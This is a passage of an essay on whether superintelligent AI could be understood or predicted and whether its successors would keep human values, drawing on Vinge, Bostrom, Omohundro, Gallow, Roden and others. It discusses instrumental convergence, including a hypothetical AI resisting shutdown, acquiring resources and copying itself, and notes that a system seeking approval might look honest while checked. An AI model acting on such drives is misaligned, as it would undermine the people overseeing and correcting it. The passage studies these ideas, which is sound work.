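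Players could have achieved some of this by copying. A player may have memorised a move from a program at home without knowing why it works, and that move could still be new to the record of human games. Since a program also judged the quality of the moves, the study partly measured how closely human play had come to match the choices of programs.

An earlier paper by Shin, Jin Kim and Minkyung Kim (2021) makes it less likely that copying alone explains the players' improvement. Players improved little when they had only the records of AlphaGo's games. They improved markedly once they could use programs that displayed their analysis, including the moves considered and the predicted continuations. People apparently learned more from seeing the machine's reasoning than from seeing only its results.

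These players understand some of the knowledge encoded in the best programs, perhaps a good deal of it, but are still much too weak to beat them in ordinary play. Leitl assumed that anyone who understood a superior mind to a meaningful extent would be its peer, but this is wrong, at least for chess and Go.

Chess also contains knowledge that seems to make no sense to anyone. Computers have worked out the best play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of these positions take more than 500 accurate moves to win. In a LessWrong discussion, *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, one side offers these endgame databases as an example of something "just plain inscrutable". The other side replies that they come from exhaustive search, not greater intelligence. A program filled in the databases by working backwards from every checkmate, without using any concept that a person might fail to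 grasp. There may be no reason for the 300th move except that all the others take longer to win. The other side also says that areas such as virus design have far more possibilities. Nobody can search through all of those, so a machine that succeeded there would need some way of telling promising designs from hopeless ones, and it might be able to teach that to people.

### Proofs that people can check but not take in

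Mathematicians have had proofs they could not fully understand since computers began to supply them. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. The proof relied on large computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was right but could not check everything. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote the whole argument in a form that a computer could verify step by step, finishing in 2014.

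This kind of verification depends on programs called proof assistants, the best known of which is Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, and the part of the program that checks this is small enough for people to inspect. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

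A proof assistant can also help people to understand. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, asked for help checking a theorem of his own that he was not quite sure of. He later wrote that while looking for the proof he could not keep all the objects in his "RAM". Volunteers divided the argument into pieces and checked them in Lean, and Scholze said he came away with a better idea of what made it work. A human wrote the proof, so people evidently reach the limit of what they can hold in mind even when no superintelligence is involved.

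On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without them could contain errors. By the next day, mathematicians had not had time to assess the collection carefully. They can be confident of the logic of the results with Lean proofs before anyone understands the arguments, whereas understanding used to come first.

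Their reception of another AI-generated paper, on number theory, suggests what they look for. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed it at length and wrote that it had "inadvertently highlighted a tighter connection" between two areas of mathematics. Some readers saw a use for its central trick beyond the proof itself. They thought it might simplify the way number theorists use probability, which would matter more than the conjecture the paper settled.

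If a specialist needed two weeks to read each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about 29 working years. More specialists could divide the work, but they would fall behind if models wrote new manuscripts faster than people could read them.

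## Can a superintelligence be predicted by those who cannot follow its thinking?

Chess players can often predict who will win a game without being able to predict its moves. They use a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the odds in that player's favour are 10^(*d*/400) to 1. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as half, a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1 and an expected score of about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives odds of 100 to 1 and an expected score of about 0.99.

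Suppose a spectator has an even chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves, which would be very good for a beginner. Her chance of guessing all of that player's moves in a 40-move game is then about one in a trillion. But if she knows the players' ratings are 800 points apart, she can expect the stronger player to score about 99 points in 100 games.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same reasoning to AlphaZero. Its author thinks the best human players cannot understand some of the program's moves, but would bet their life savings that it would win 100 games before a team of all the world's grandmasters won one. Nobody has held such a match, but few chess players would bet against AlphaZero.

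The unpredictability claim is that humans can form no useful expectations about a world that superintelligence has shaped. It goes further than the incomprehensibility claim, because people can form expectations about a mind they do not understand by using its past results, its known aims, or limits that apply to every mind. The unpredictability claim is true only if none of these would help.

Nielsen noted in the 1998 debate that understanding does not guarantee prediction either. Meteorologists understand a good deal about how the atmosphere works, but they cannot say whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day next month.

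### Why it matters whether anything is predictable

Vinge stated the claim most strongly in interviews. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, reproduced in *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010), he called things after the Singularity "completely unknowable". In a 2011 interview, Ottinger asked him whether the Singularity was more likely to be good or bad for humans, and whether anyone could influence the outcome. Vinge replied that the consequences were "essentially unknowable".

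Bostrom objected in 1998 that anyone who believed a superintelligence was completely unpredictable would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. If a company were choosing between two designs for a superintelligence and nobody could form any expectation about what either would do, it might as well choose at random. But even a small known difference would be useful. If one design had a 51 per cent chance of turning out well and the other 50 per cent, the company would have good reason to choose the first, given how much was at stake.

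Bostrom's argument does not disprove the unpredictability claim, because the future might be beyond anyone's power to steer. But people who believe the claim cannot consistently warn that the Singularity is dangerous or recommend one path to it over another. Vinge did both. In his reply to the debate, he wrote that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" than a fast one. He also thought a fast transition might cause human extinction if two states were racing to build a superintelligence, each taking greater risks as the other caught up.

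### Predicting the result from the goal

Elo's method relies on past results, and nobody has a record of how superintelligences behave. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes another basis for prediction. Yudkowsky imagined the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky was not a strong enough player to tell their skill apart from a single position, so he would guess the same next move for either man. His belief that Kasparov was the better player was a prediction about how the game would end, which he could make because he knew that Kasparov wanted to win and was very good at winning.

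His other example was a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He could not predict whether his friend would turn left or right at the next junction, but he could confidently predict that they would reach the airport. For that he needed to know that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, could plan a route and knew the city, but not what the route was or even where in the city they had started.

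Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as it did by making those moves, so its programmers had to give up the ability to foresee them. They still knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a website about AI safety, extends this to machines that design their own successors. The designer has to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

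The related article *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to distinguish predicting moves from predicting results. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a chess player facing it writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. An imaginary program called RandomBlue then chooses its moves at random according to her probabilities. In any given position, she has the same expectations about both programs' next moves, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

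Her expectations about single moves do not determine her expectation about the whole game, because she cannot calculate all the ways the moves might combine. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought poor, she suspects she has missed something, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, she expects to win sooner.

We can also make this kind of prediction about things that have no intelligence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Its owner can predict the room's temperature months ahead but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

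The method fails if we do not know the player's goal, and knowing it matters more when the player is more capable. Suppose a gambler has secretly paid Kasparov to lose to Mr G. Kasparov is skilful enough to lose to anyone he likes, so Mr G will almost certainly win, and a spectator who relied on the ratings would confidently predict the wrong result.

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Developers who train a neural network can only infer its goals from its behaviour and from the limited parts of its workings they understand. A system whose goal was honesty might behave just like one whose goal was approval for as long as its developers could check its answers.

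Even if we knew a superintelligence's goal, we could predict only the outcomes that the goal concerns. A spectator who knows that Kasparov will win doesn't know whether he will finish with both knights. If a superintelligence wanted only to prove theorems, we could predict that it would prove a great many, but we might have no idea whether it would leave us any farmland. If two equally capable superintelligences had conflicting goals, we could not predict which would win just by knowing both goals.

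### Limits that apply to every mind

Nielsen thought that people could make some predictions without knowing a superintelligence's goals. He took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and pointed out that prediction seldom requires certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. He defined prediction as assigning different probabilities to different possible futures. Vinge's claim would then be true only if we had no reason to think any future more likely than another, and Nielsen thought it ridiculous to suppose that we had none.

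He suggested starting with what physics rules out. Einstein's 1905 theory implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think nobody can. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without discovering new physics. Mathematics also sets limits. For example, no ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently solve the problem called Succinct Circuit Value.

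Another contributor, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, predicted that even superhumans would not travel faster than light. Vinge replied that some of the barriers we regard as immutable may be misconceptions, and his reply applies to Nielsen too. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the related example of someone in the eleventh century who might not recognise the blueprint of a modern air conditioner as a way to cool a room, because they would not know all the physical laws it uses. People in that position cannot easily say how much a more capable mind could achieve.

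This objection is stronger against some of Nielsen's limits than against others. New physics might conceivably allow faster signals, but it could not overturn a valid proof about what ordinary and quantum computers can do. It might make another kind of computer possible, though Nielsen thought that even a computer based on string theory would probably not solve Succinct Circuit Value efficiently.

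Chaos limits what a superintelligence could itself predict. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* reports that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical records. If the errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

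But a mind can sometimes control what it cannot predict. A farmer who doesn't know whether it will rain next month can still build a greenhouse. A superintelligence that met one of these limits might likewise reach its goal another way, so the limits rule out some methods but give us little basis for predicting the result. Nielsen accepted that such constraints are perhaps not the most interesting. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about the politics or economy of a world with superintelligence, since people find these hard to forecast even in their own societies.

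### Competition and trade

Bostrom thought that if many independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable. For example, one that wasted energy would tend to lose ground to others that used it well, so an observer could expect the survivors to waste little. Finney, who had argued that insects cope with humans without understanding them, thought humans might be able to predict posthumans from similar principles of selection.

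Sandberg applied another economic principle, comparative advantage. A group that is better than its neighbours at everything can still gain by concentrating on what it does best and trading for the rest. Superintelligences might therefore have a reason to trade with humans. But the principle shows only that trade can be better than no trade, and a superintelligence might gain more by taking what humans own.

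Yudkowsky doubted in 1998 that such reasoning would survive the Singularity. He asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, or even more than one agent. When asked what life would be like afterwards, he answered "Mu", a Zen Buddhist reply that rejects the question. Bostrom's prediction partly allowed for these doubts, because it applied only if there were several competitors, and he suspected that there might be just one. Resources would probably still be limited, because any mind that can grow could use more energy than it has. Economic predictions would be harder to make if superintelligences merged and split, as Vinge imagined, but economists already study companies that do both.

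### Expansion and the silent sky

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, it would cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years. Our galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so if superintelligences had arisen often and spread this way, one should have reached us long ago, but astronomers have found no sign of any.

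This is a version of Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no evidence of other civilisations. Vinge told Kelly that the two main explanations were that civilisations destroy themselves or that they become so strange that nobody can interact with them. He increasingly favoured the second, because he could see humans becoming strange "before my very eyes". In an interview with Blaschke, he compared the mystery of the silent sky with the mystery of what follows the Singularity. If his explanation is right, successors may do nothing we would recognise as expansion, and Bostrom's prediction is wrong.

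Bostrom rejected that explanation, and Vinge himself became less sure of it, writing in his 1998 reply that self-destruction would explain the paradox better than the Singularity would. His earlier explanation also requires nearly all civilisations to become strange in a way that makes them undetectable. If each had a 90 per cent chance of becoming undetectable, the chance that 100 of them had all done so would be about 1 in 38,000. Explaining the silence this way therefore means making a confident prediction about how superintelligences behave.

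The silence may mean that nobody else is there. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord took account of how little scientists know about each step from lifeless planets to detectable civilisations. They put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at between 39 and 85 per cent. If we are, the silence neither supports nor refutes Bostrom's prediction, because it gives no evidence of what superintelligences do.

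### The track hypothesis

Bostrom's most ambitious prediction concerned the state in which the world would end up. He called it the *track hypothesis* and reasoned as follows.

1. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence what those superintelligences value.
2. Superintelligences will have advanced technology, which will give them great power to make the world fit their values.
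3. Each value has an *attractor*, the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours.
4. Only a fairly small number of values are plausible, namely those that many influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence is created.
5. The future therefore has a limited number of tracks, and once events are on one of them, they will continue until they reach its attractor.

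If this is right, someone who could predict the values of a few influential people could predict the distant future of the universe, at least in outline.

However, a small difference between two values can lead to very different worlds. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that wants only park benches. If it wanted as many benches as possible, it would make each one as small as its definition of a bench allowed, but if it wanted as much seating as possible, it might build a single, enormously long bench. An observer who knew only that it liked benches could not tell which to expect. Bostrom also acknowledged that even if we knew the value exactly, it might be hard to work out which physical structures would best satisfy it.

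The hypothesis also assumes that the winning value has no upper limit. Someone who wants everyone to have a home, enough food and good company does not need to rearrange distant galaxies. If influential people mostly have values of this kind, or compromise between several values, the world may not settle into any of Bostrom's attractors. He also accepted that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values nobody intended. In that case, knowing what its creators wanted would not help us predict what it would do.

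### Means that serve many ends

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. If it is true, people can predict something about a superintelligence without knowing its final goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could infer that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

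The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that, without special precautions by its designers, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while it was off. It would also try to acquire more resources and copy itself. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom listed similar aims that a superintelligence might pursue as means to its final goals: survival, keeping those goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He warned that its behaviour would still not be easy to predict, because it might pursue these aims in ways nobody had thought of.

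The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked whether rationality alone would make an agent with randomly selected desires more likely to make some choices than others. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and choose options that gave it more choices later, but would have no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list. Gallow concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

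Suppose that one door leads to a single room and another to a corridor with nine rooms. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the ten rooms, it has a 90 per cent chance of taking the door to the corridor. An observer who cannot tell which room the agent prefers can therefore still predict that it will probably take the door that leads to more choices.

A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that money, energy and computing power usually give their owner more choices, so Gallow's own results support at least part of Bostrom's list. Developers also do not choose an AI system's goals at random, which limits both what we can infer about real systems from Gallow's model and any argument that relies on the same means being useful for most possible goals.

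Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, took a position between the two. He found some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thought the claim might not help much in predicting behaviour. We cannot always say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. For example, an agent that wanted to study distant stars might prefer a mountain top to a newspaper, while one that wanted to win elections would prefer the newspaper. Tarsney thought the claim more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal.

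### "Unknowable" as the end of inquiry

Sandberg and Hanson complained that calling the future unknowable stops people from inquiring. Their complaint applies even to these limited predictions. Sandberg added that people who saw the event as destiny often felt helpless. Hanson reported that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for trying to analyse what would follow, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. He saw no sharp horizon in the future, only the usual "fog of possibilities" that thickens the further ahead we look.

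Vinge kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but said he liked to speculate about them anyway, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition were gradual. In the email exchange with Finney and colleagues, he joked that he had no business speculating, then said he thought some scenarios more likely than others, which counts as prediction by Nielsen's definition.

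In his 2008 interview with Orban, he explained more fully why speed mattered. If the transition took years, human actions could affect the outcome, and people might become more intelligent along the way. The limits of present-day minds would then matter less. He recalled a 1982 conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who agreed with him about what was coming but disagreed that it would be unintelligible. Moravec expected the change to seem smooth to anyone taking part in it, and he intended to "ride that curve". Participants would not need to foresee the whole transition at the start, because they could revise their expectations at each stage.

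Speculation may be even more valuable if the transition is fast. Vinge thought a superintelligence might conceivably transform the world in about a hundred hours. People would then have almost no time to correct a mistake, so they could influence the outcome only by thinking about it beforehand.

The table lists the main predictions, roughly from most to least certain.

| Prediction | Confidence | Ground | Main doubt |
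|---|---|---|---|
| It will not efficiently solve problems that are provably intractable | High | Mathematical proof | It may need to solve only easier cases, or may use a new kind of computer |
| It will not send signals faster than light | High | Well-tested physics | The physics may need revision |
| It will succeed at tasks where it has a known goal and far greater skill than its opponents | High | Past results and knowledge of the goal | Its real goal may be different |
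| It will protect its goals and keep its options open | Moderate | Instrumental convergence | The best means may depend on the goal |
| Competing superintelligences will avoid waste | Moderate | Economic rationality | There may be only one |
| It will spread through space | Uncertain | Resources help with many goals | It may not want to expand |
| The world will settle into a state that maximises some value | Low | The track hypothesis | Its values may be unknown, limited or in conflict |
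| Its society will have particular institutions | Very low | Comparison with human societies | These are hard to forecast even among humans |
| It will take particular actions in a complex situation | Very low | Our own guess at the best action | Predicting them reliably would take equal skill |

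## Would successors keep human traits and values?

If successors had human goals, people could predict a good deal about them, because people know from experience what such goals lead to. The argument that successors would keep nothing familiar starts from the large number of other possible kinds of mind.

### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman set out to describe the structure of the space of possible minds, as Yampolskiy recalls in *The Universe of Minds* (2014). Yampolskiy treats every mind as software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

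Yudkowsky drew a well-known map of possible minds in 2008. All human minds fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ too much from one another. The region around the dot holds minds that may be far more capable but are still people in a sense we would understand. The next region holds all the minds these might grow into, and the rest of the map holds everything else, including artificial minds too odd to count even as posthuman.

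He used the map to warn against claims about what "AIs" in general will do. A trillion bits could specify up to 2 to the power of a trillion different minds, a number with about 300 billion digits. Any one of them could disprove a claim about all minds, or confirm a claim that at least one mind has some strange property.

Yudkowsky added that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which at least share ancient cellular machinery. The example is weaker than it looks, because things made of the same parts can be very different, as a brick cathedral and a brick garden wall are. Likewise, a machine with no biological parts could still think much as a person does.

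The huge range of possible minds is also weak evidence about which minds anyone will build. Nearly every possible string of a thousand letters is gibberish, but publishers print hardly any of those strings. Engineers don't pick minds or goals at random either, so anyone who argues from the range of possible minds that successors will be unlike humans has to show that engineers' methods lead to such minds.

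### Any goal with any degree of intelligence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) points out that someone who saw the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side might be unable to tell which was whose, even though their minds seem to have been very different. Under a microscope the brains would look even more alike, with the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron. People notice the differences between human minds because they are used to comparing humans only with each other.

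Bostrom argued that an artificial mind's motives could be far less like humans' motives than an alien's would be. An intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring, and if it lived in groups, it might resent members who did not do their share. A machine need not care about any of these. Bostrom imagined one whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

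His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Someone who believes in objective moral truths may object that a superintelligence would discover them and act on them. Bostrom's reply depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

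This answers the objection but makes the thesis more modest. Bostrom granted that full rationality might require some further faculty, and that a being with that faculty might be unable to ignore moral truths. His thesis is only that a superintelligence could lack that faculty. Many superintelligences might share some of our values if moral truths exist and the faculty usually develops along with skill at planning, but nobody knows whether either condition holds.

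Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and he noted that some combinations of intelligence and goals might be much harder to build than others. In 2012 he thought it would be easier to make a machine with a simple goal than one with human-like values. That was reasonable when people expected programmers to write the goal into the code. Developers now train their systems on enormous amounts of human writing, and have found it difficult to instil exactly the goals they intend, whether simple or complicated.

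### Roden's disconnection thesis

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) tried to define what would make a descendant of ours cease to be human, without assuming that it would be more intelligent or in any way better. He started from the idea that people have never lived as purely biological creatures. They depend on languages, laws, cities and machines, which depend on people in turn. He called this network the *Wide Human* and included in it anything that both depends on the network and contributes to it, even farm animals and toothbrushes.

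A *wide descendant* is anything that results from a technical process caused by part of the network, or by an earlier wide descendant. According to the *disconnection thesis*, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it stopped belonging to the Wide Human because of technical alteration, or descends from a being that did. A being can stop belonging only if it can function and reproduce outside the network.

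Roden defined posthumans by their independence, whereas most writers define them by their abilities. By his definition, copies of a scanned brain that settled on an asteroid, mined their own metal and built their own computers would be posthuman, even if they all remembered the same human childhood. A machine whose thoughts nobody could follow would still belong to the Wide Human if it needed people to run its power station. Roden accepted that one cannot infer from disconnection alone what a posthuman is like inside. The thesis therefore allows for successors of any degree of strangeness, but it is not evidence that they would be strange.

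Roden's case for taking extreme strangeness seriously concerns the form of human thought. People have beliefs and desires that they can express in sentences, such as the belief that Lima is in Peru. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that beliefs can be mistaken, and that people acquire this understanding by sharing a language. If Davidson was right, beings who gave up language might also stop having beliefs of this kind. Roden imagined minds joined by "non-symbolic workspaces", which would let them think together in a rich way without sentences. They would lose a central human capacity and gain one for which we have no concept, so it would be hard to say whether they had been enhanced.

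Such beings would still need something that functioned like beliefs. If two of them designed a bridge together and their shared model represented one pier as stronger than it was, the bridge might collapse. They would be wrong about the pier even if no sentence described their mistake. An observer could learn something about how they pictured the pier by watching what they built.

Metzinger, another philosopher whom Roden discussed, suggested that a swarm of mobile processing units might have experiences without any sense of being a self. Roden thought such a being might be unable to experience its life as going well or badly. Many human ideas about how to treat others, such as respecting their choices, would then be hard to apply. Roden also warned that our failure to imagine such experiences may only reflect how human minds work.

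In *Posthuman Life*, published the following year, Roden complained that people who argue about human enhancement project "a human face onto an empty screen". He thought both enthusiasts and critics assume that the successor will be an improved or spoiled version of us, when it might not share our kind of subjectivity or our morality.

Even so, Roden did not think that posthumans would be impossible to understand in principle. He rejected the idea that humans have an essence, a set of properties that nothing human could lack. He argued that without an essence, there is no fixed limit to what humans could understand, and so no fixed class of beings they could never understand. This does not follow for people as they are now, because their memories are limited whether or not there is a human essence, but the argument is stronger for people who can change. Roden suggested that the technology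 that produced posthumans might also produce intermediaries who could think in both ways and interpret for each side.

Roden expected that people could not infer the important features of posthumans from the technology beforehand. They would have to let the process run to find out, although after one disconnection they might be able to predict others of the same type. He concluded that we have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming them, since otherwise we could not judge whether they were a good thing. He acknowledged that a disconnection might go very badly, and considered the principle that people should avoid an activity until someone shows it is safe. He replied that, in its strictest form, this principle would forbid almost every decision about technology, including the decision to give one up. But a less strict version could still justify waiting when people might not survive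 a first mistake.

### Minds that merge and divide

Vinge thought strongly superhuman minds would copy themselves, merge and change size, and his 1996 essay described what a society of them might be like. Billions of computing nodes, many of them more capable than a human, form a single worldwide system. Some nodes, such as those with slow connections to the rest, have a recognisable identity, but these divisions keep shifting. A very large self may break up into "smaller souls", some perhaps only as large as a human mind, to do work that requires moving around.

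Many human values would be hard to apply to minds that can split and merge. If a mind makes a promise and then splits into six, two of which merge with other minds, it is unclear who has to keep the promise. The same problem affects punishment and property. Bostrom considered a similar population, whose members could swap memories and rewrite their own personalities, and thought it might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of persons. An agent's final goals might then be the best way to tell it from other continuing agents, and values might last even though nobody remained the same person.

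In the exchange with Finney and colleagues, Sullivan replied that much of this had already happened. He compared Vinge's minds to Silicon Valley companies, which form, merge, split up and have their parts reused. Similarly, a huge organisation formed to put people on the Moon and later dissolved. Sullivan granted that joining brains directly would change what it means to be an individual, perhaps beyond recognition. Above the level of the individual, he expected the process to work as it does in the modern economy, though more efficiently, and thought an economist might notice only slightly faster growth.

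Michael Lorrey argued in the same exchange that the Singularity is only a horizon, which recedes as people approach it because their own intelligence grows too and they always think of themselves as human. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would probably see it that way, but he objected that the word "horizon" suggests the same person is there throughout the journey. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. The child certainly includes everything the embryo was, but Vinge thought the change too great to describe as simply an enhancement.

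The comparison with an embryo growing into a child fits bodies better than values. The child looks nothing like the embryo but keeps its genes almost unchanged, so much can be inherited despite a complete change of form. But a four-cell embryo has no memories, attachments or aims, so we cannot learn from it whether these would survive such growth. A child growing into an adult is a closer comparison, though the change is much smaller. Few adults still want what they wanted at age four, but many still love the same people.

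### What successors could inherit

The most direct way to make a successor resemble humans would be to copy a human brain. Bostrom thought a digital mind made this way might inherit the motives of the person it came from, and might keep some of them after engineers made it superintelligent. He cautioned that the copying, or later operation or enhancement, could corrupt its values.

Hanson worked out the consequences in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated brains, or "ems". He assumed that engineers could copy a brain in enough detail to make it work but did not understand it well enough to redesign it. Ems would therefore have human personalities: they would fall in love, gossip, care about their status and remember growing up as ordinary people. He predicted their wages, cities and working habits using standard economics and social science, an approach that relies on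 ems having human psychology.

Hanson's emulated people, or ems, would not be a fair sample of humanity. Because employers could copy the most productive workers as often as they wanted, he expected most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, less than one in eight million of those now alive. Those people would probably be unusually willing to work long hours. He also expected a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain and the era of ems to last perhaps a year or two, in which they would live through a thousand years or more. He did not claim to know what would follow. His book therefore supports likeness only at the beginning of the process, when successors could still be recognisably human in everything except their bodies.

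Language models inherit human traits in a different way. A model first learns to predict text that people have written, and then developers train it further to give answers that people or other models rate highly. It acquires human languages and concepts this way, along with many human prejudices. But a model can predict what people write without sharing their values. To continue a nurse's diary or a fraudster's email, it has to represent what the writer wants, but it need not have the same goals.

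This inheritance could also wear away. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, and systems that learn more from the results of their own actions have less need to imitate people. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of machines took nine-tenths of its character from the previous generation and the rest from new sources. About 35 per cent of the human inheritance would remain after ten generations, and less than 0.003 per cent after a hundred. Any steady loss eventually removes almost everything unless something protects or recreates the inheritance.

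### Why unrelated minds might reach the same ideas

Marvin Minsky argued that minds with separate origins would have much in common. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he reasoned that every intelligent being has limited time, space and materials, so it must find efficient ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and to remember procedures that have worked.

Minsky also argued that very simple and useful ideas are rare, so different searches will tend to find the same ones. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had tested this by examining the simplest possible computing machines, starting with those that had the fewest rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped at once, many erased their data, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, a form of counting. Minsky concluded that an alien intelligence would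 very probably discover arithmetic too, because nothing nearly as simple does the same job.

The experiment supports his conclusion about counting better than his conclusion about minds. Simple machines are alike because there are few of them, but the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of rules. A superintelligence could have ideas so complicated that two minds might never arrive at the same one. It would probably still have arithmetic, just as people who learn calculus still count.

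Minsky also limited his argument to beings that still cared about survival, communication and control of the physical world. He thought that beings who had moved beyond these concerns might value things we could not sympathise with. Even if beings who still had these concerns converged on the same ideas, they would not necessarily share final goals, just as two armies can use the same arithmetic against each other.

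Convergence could still produce some familiar behaviour. Successors who had to deal with one another repeatedly would have a reason to keep agreements and remember who had cheated, which people might recognise as honesty and holding grudges. They might not behave this way towards humans, because a being has less reason to keep agreements with someone who can neither help nor harm it.

### Preserving values for a very long time

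Human institutions change their values partly because their members die, and each new generation has to be taught those values and does not always agree with them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI would remove this cause of change. They thought institutions run by AI systems could faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and possibly trillions, unless something from outside stopped them. Preserving values or institutions for a very long time by deliberate or technical means is called *lock-in*.

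Preserving a digital record of values is technically easy. The record, whether of a set of values or of a whole mind that holds them, is a long string of bits. An institution could keep three copies, compare them regularly, and replace any bit that differs from the other two. If each bit in each copy independently has a probability *p* of being wrong, the majority is wrong about a given bit with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. When *p* is one in a billion, this is about 3 in 10¹⁸.

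A terabyte contains 8 trillion bits. If the institution compares the copies once a year and *p* is the chance that a given bit develops an error that year, a single copy would collect about 8,000 errors annually. With three copies, the majority would be wrong on a bit about once in 42,000 years. With five, this would happen about once in 12 trillion years.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which is much harder to guarantee than a low error rate. One faulty repair program could damage all five in the same way. If such an event had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the expected wait would be a million years, however many copies there were.

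Accurate copying also does not settle what the record means. The American constitution has forbidden "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, and the wording has not changed. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that it allowed states to execute people for murders they had committed at sixteen, and in 2005 the court reversed that ruling. A rule requiring successors to respect persons would raise similar questions, such as whether half of a divided mind is a person. Finnveden and colleagues proposed keeping whole minds as well as rules, so that later systems could consult the minds that had originally understood the values. This would help a great deal with familiar questions, but less with questions so new that the original minds had no view about them, because two copies of a mind might disagree if they heard the arguments in a different order.

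An institution that solved both problems could still lose to a rival. Finnveden and colleagues expected such an institution to last if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together and gave it the means to defend itself. If it were not dominant, a system that spent some of its resources on preserving old values might fall behind one that did not. Even a dominant institution might encounter a stronger extraterrestrial rival.

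The values might also change from within. Bostrom expected agents to protect their final goals, but he gave several exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or because others wanted it to. One of its final goals might be to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. It might also delete part of its values if storing them used more resources than they were ever likely to justify.

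Finally, lock-in preserves whatever values are in force when it begins. If those came from a cruel government or an error in training, lock-in would keep successors unlike most of us for just as long. It therefore supports the view that human values could last, but also makes the first successors' values more important.

### How closely present AI systems resemble people

Researchers have begun to measure how alike different artificial minds are. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that large networks are converging on the same representation of reality even when they learn from different kinds of data.

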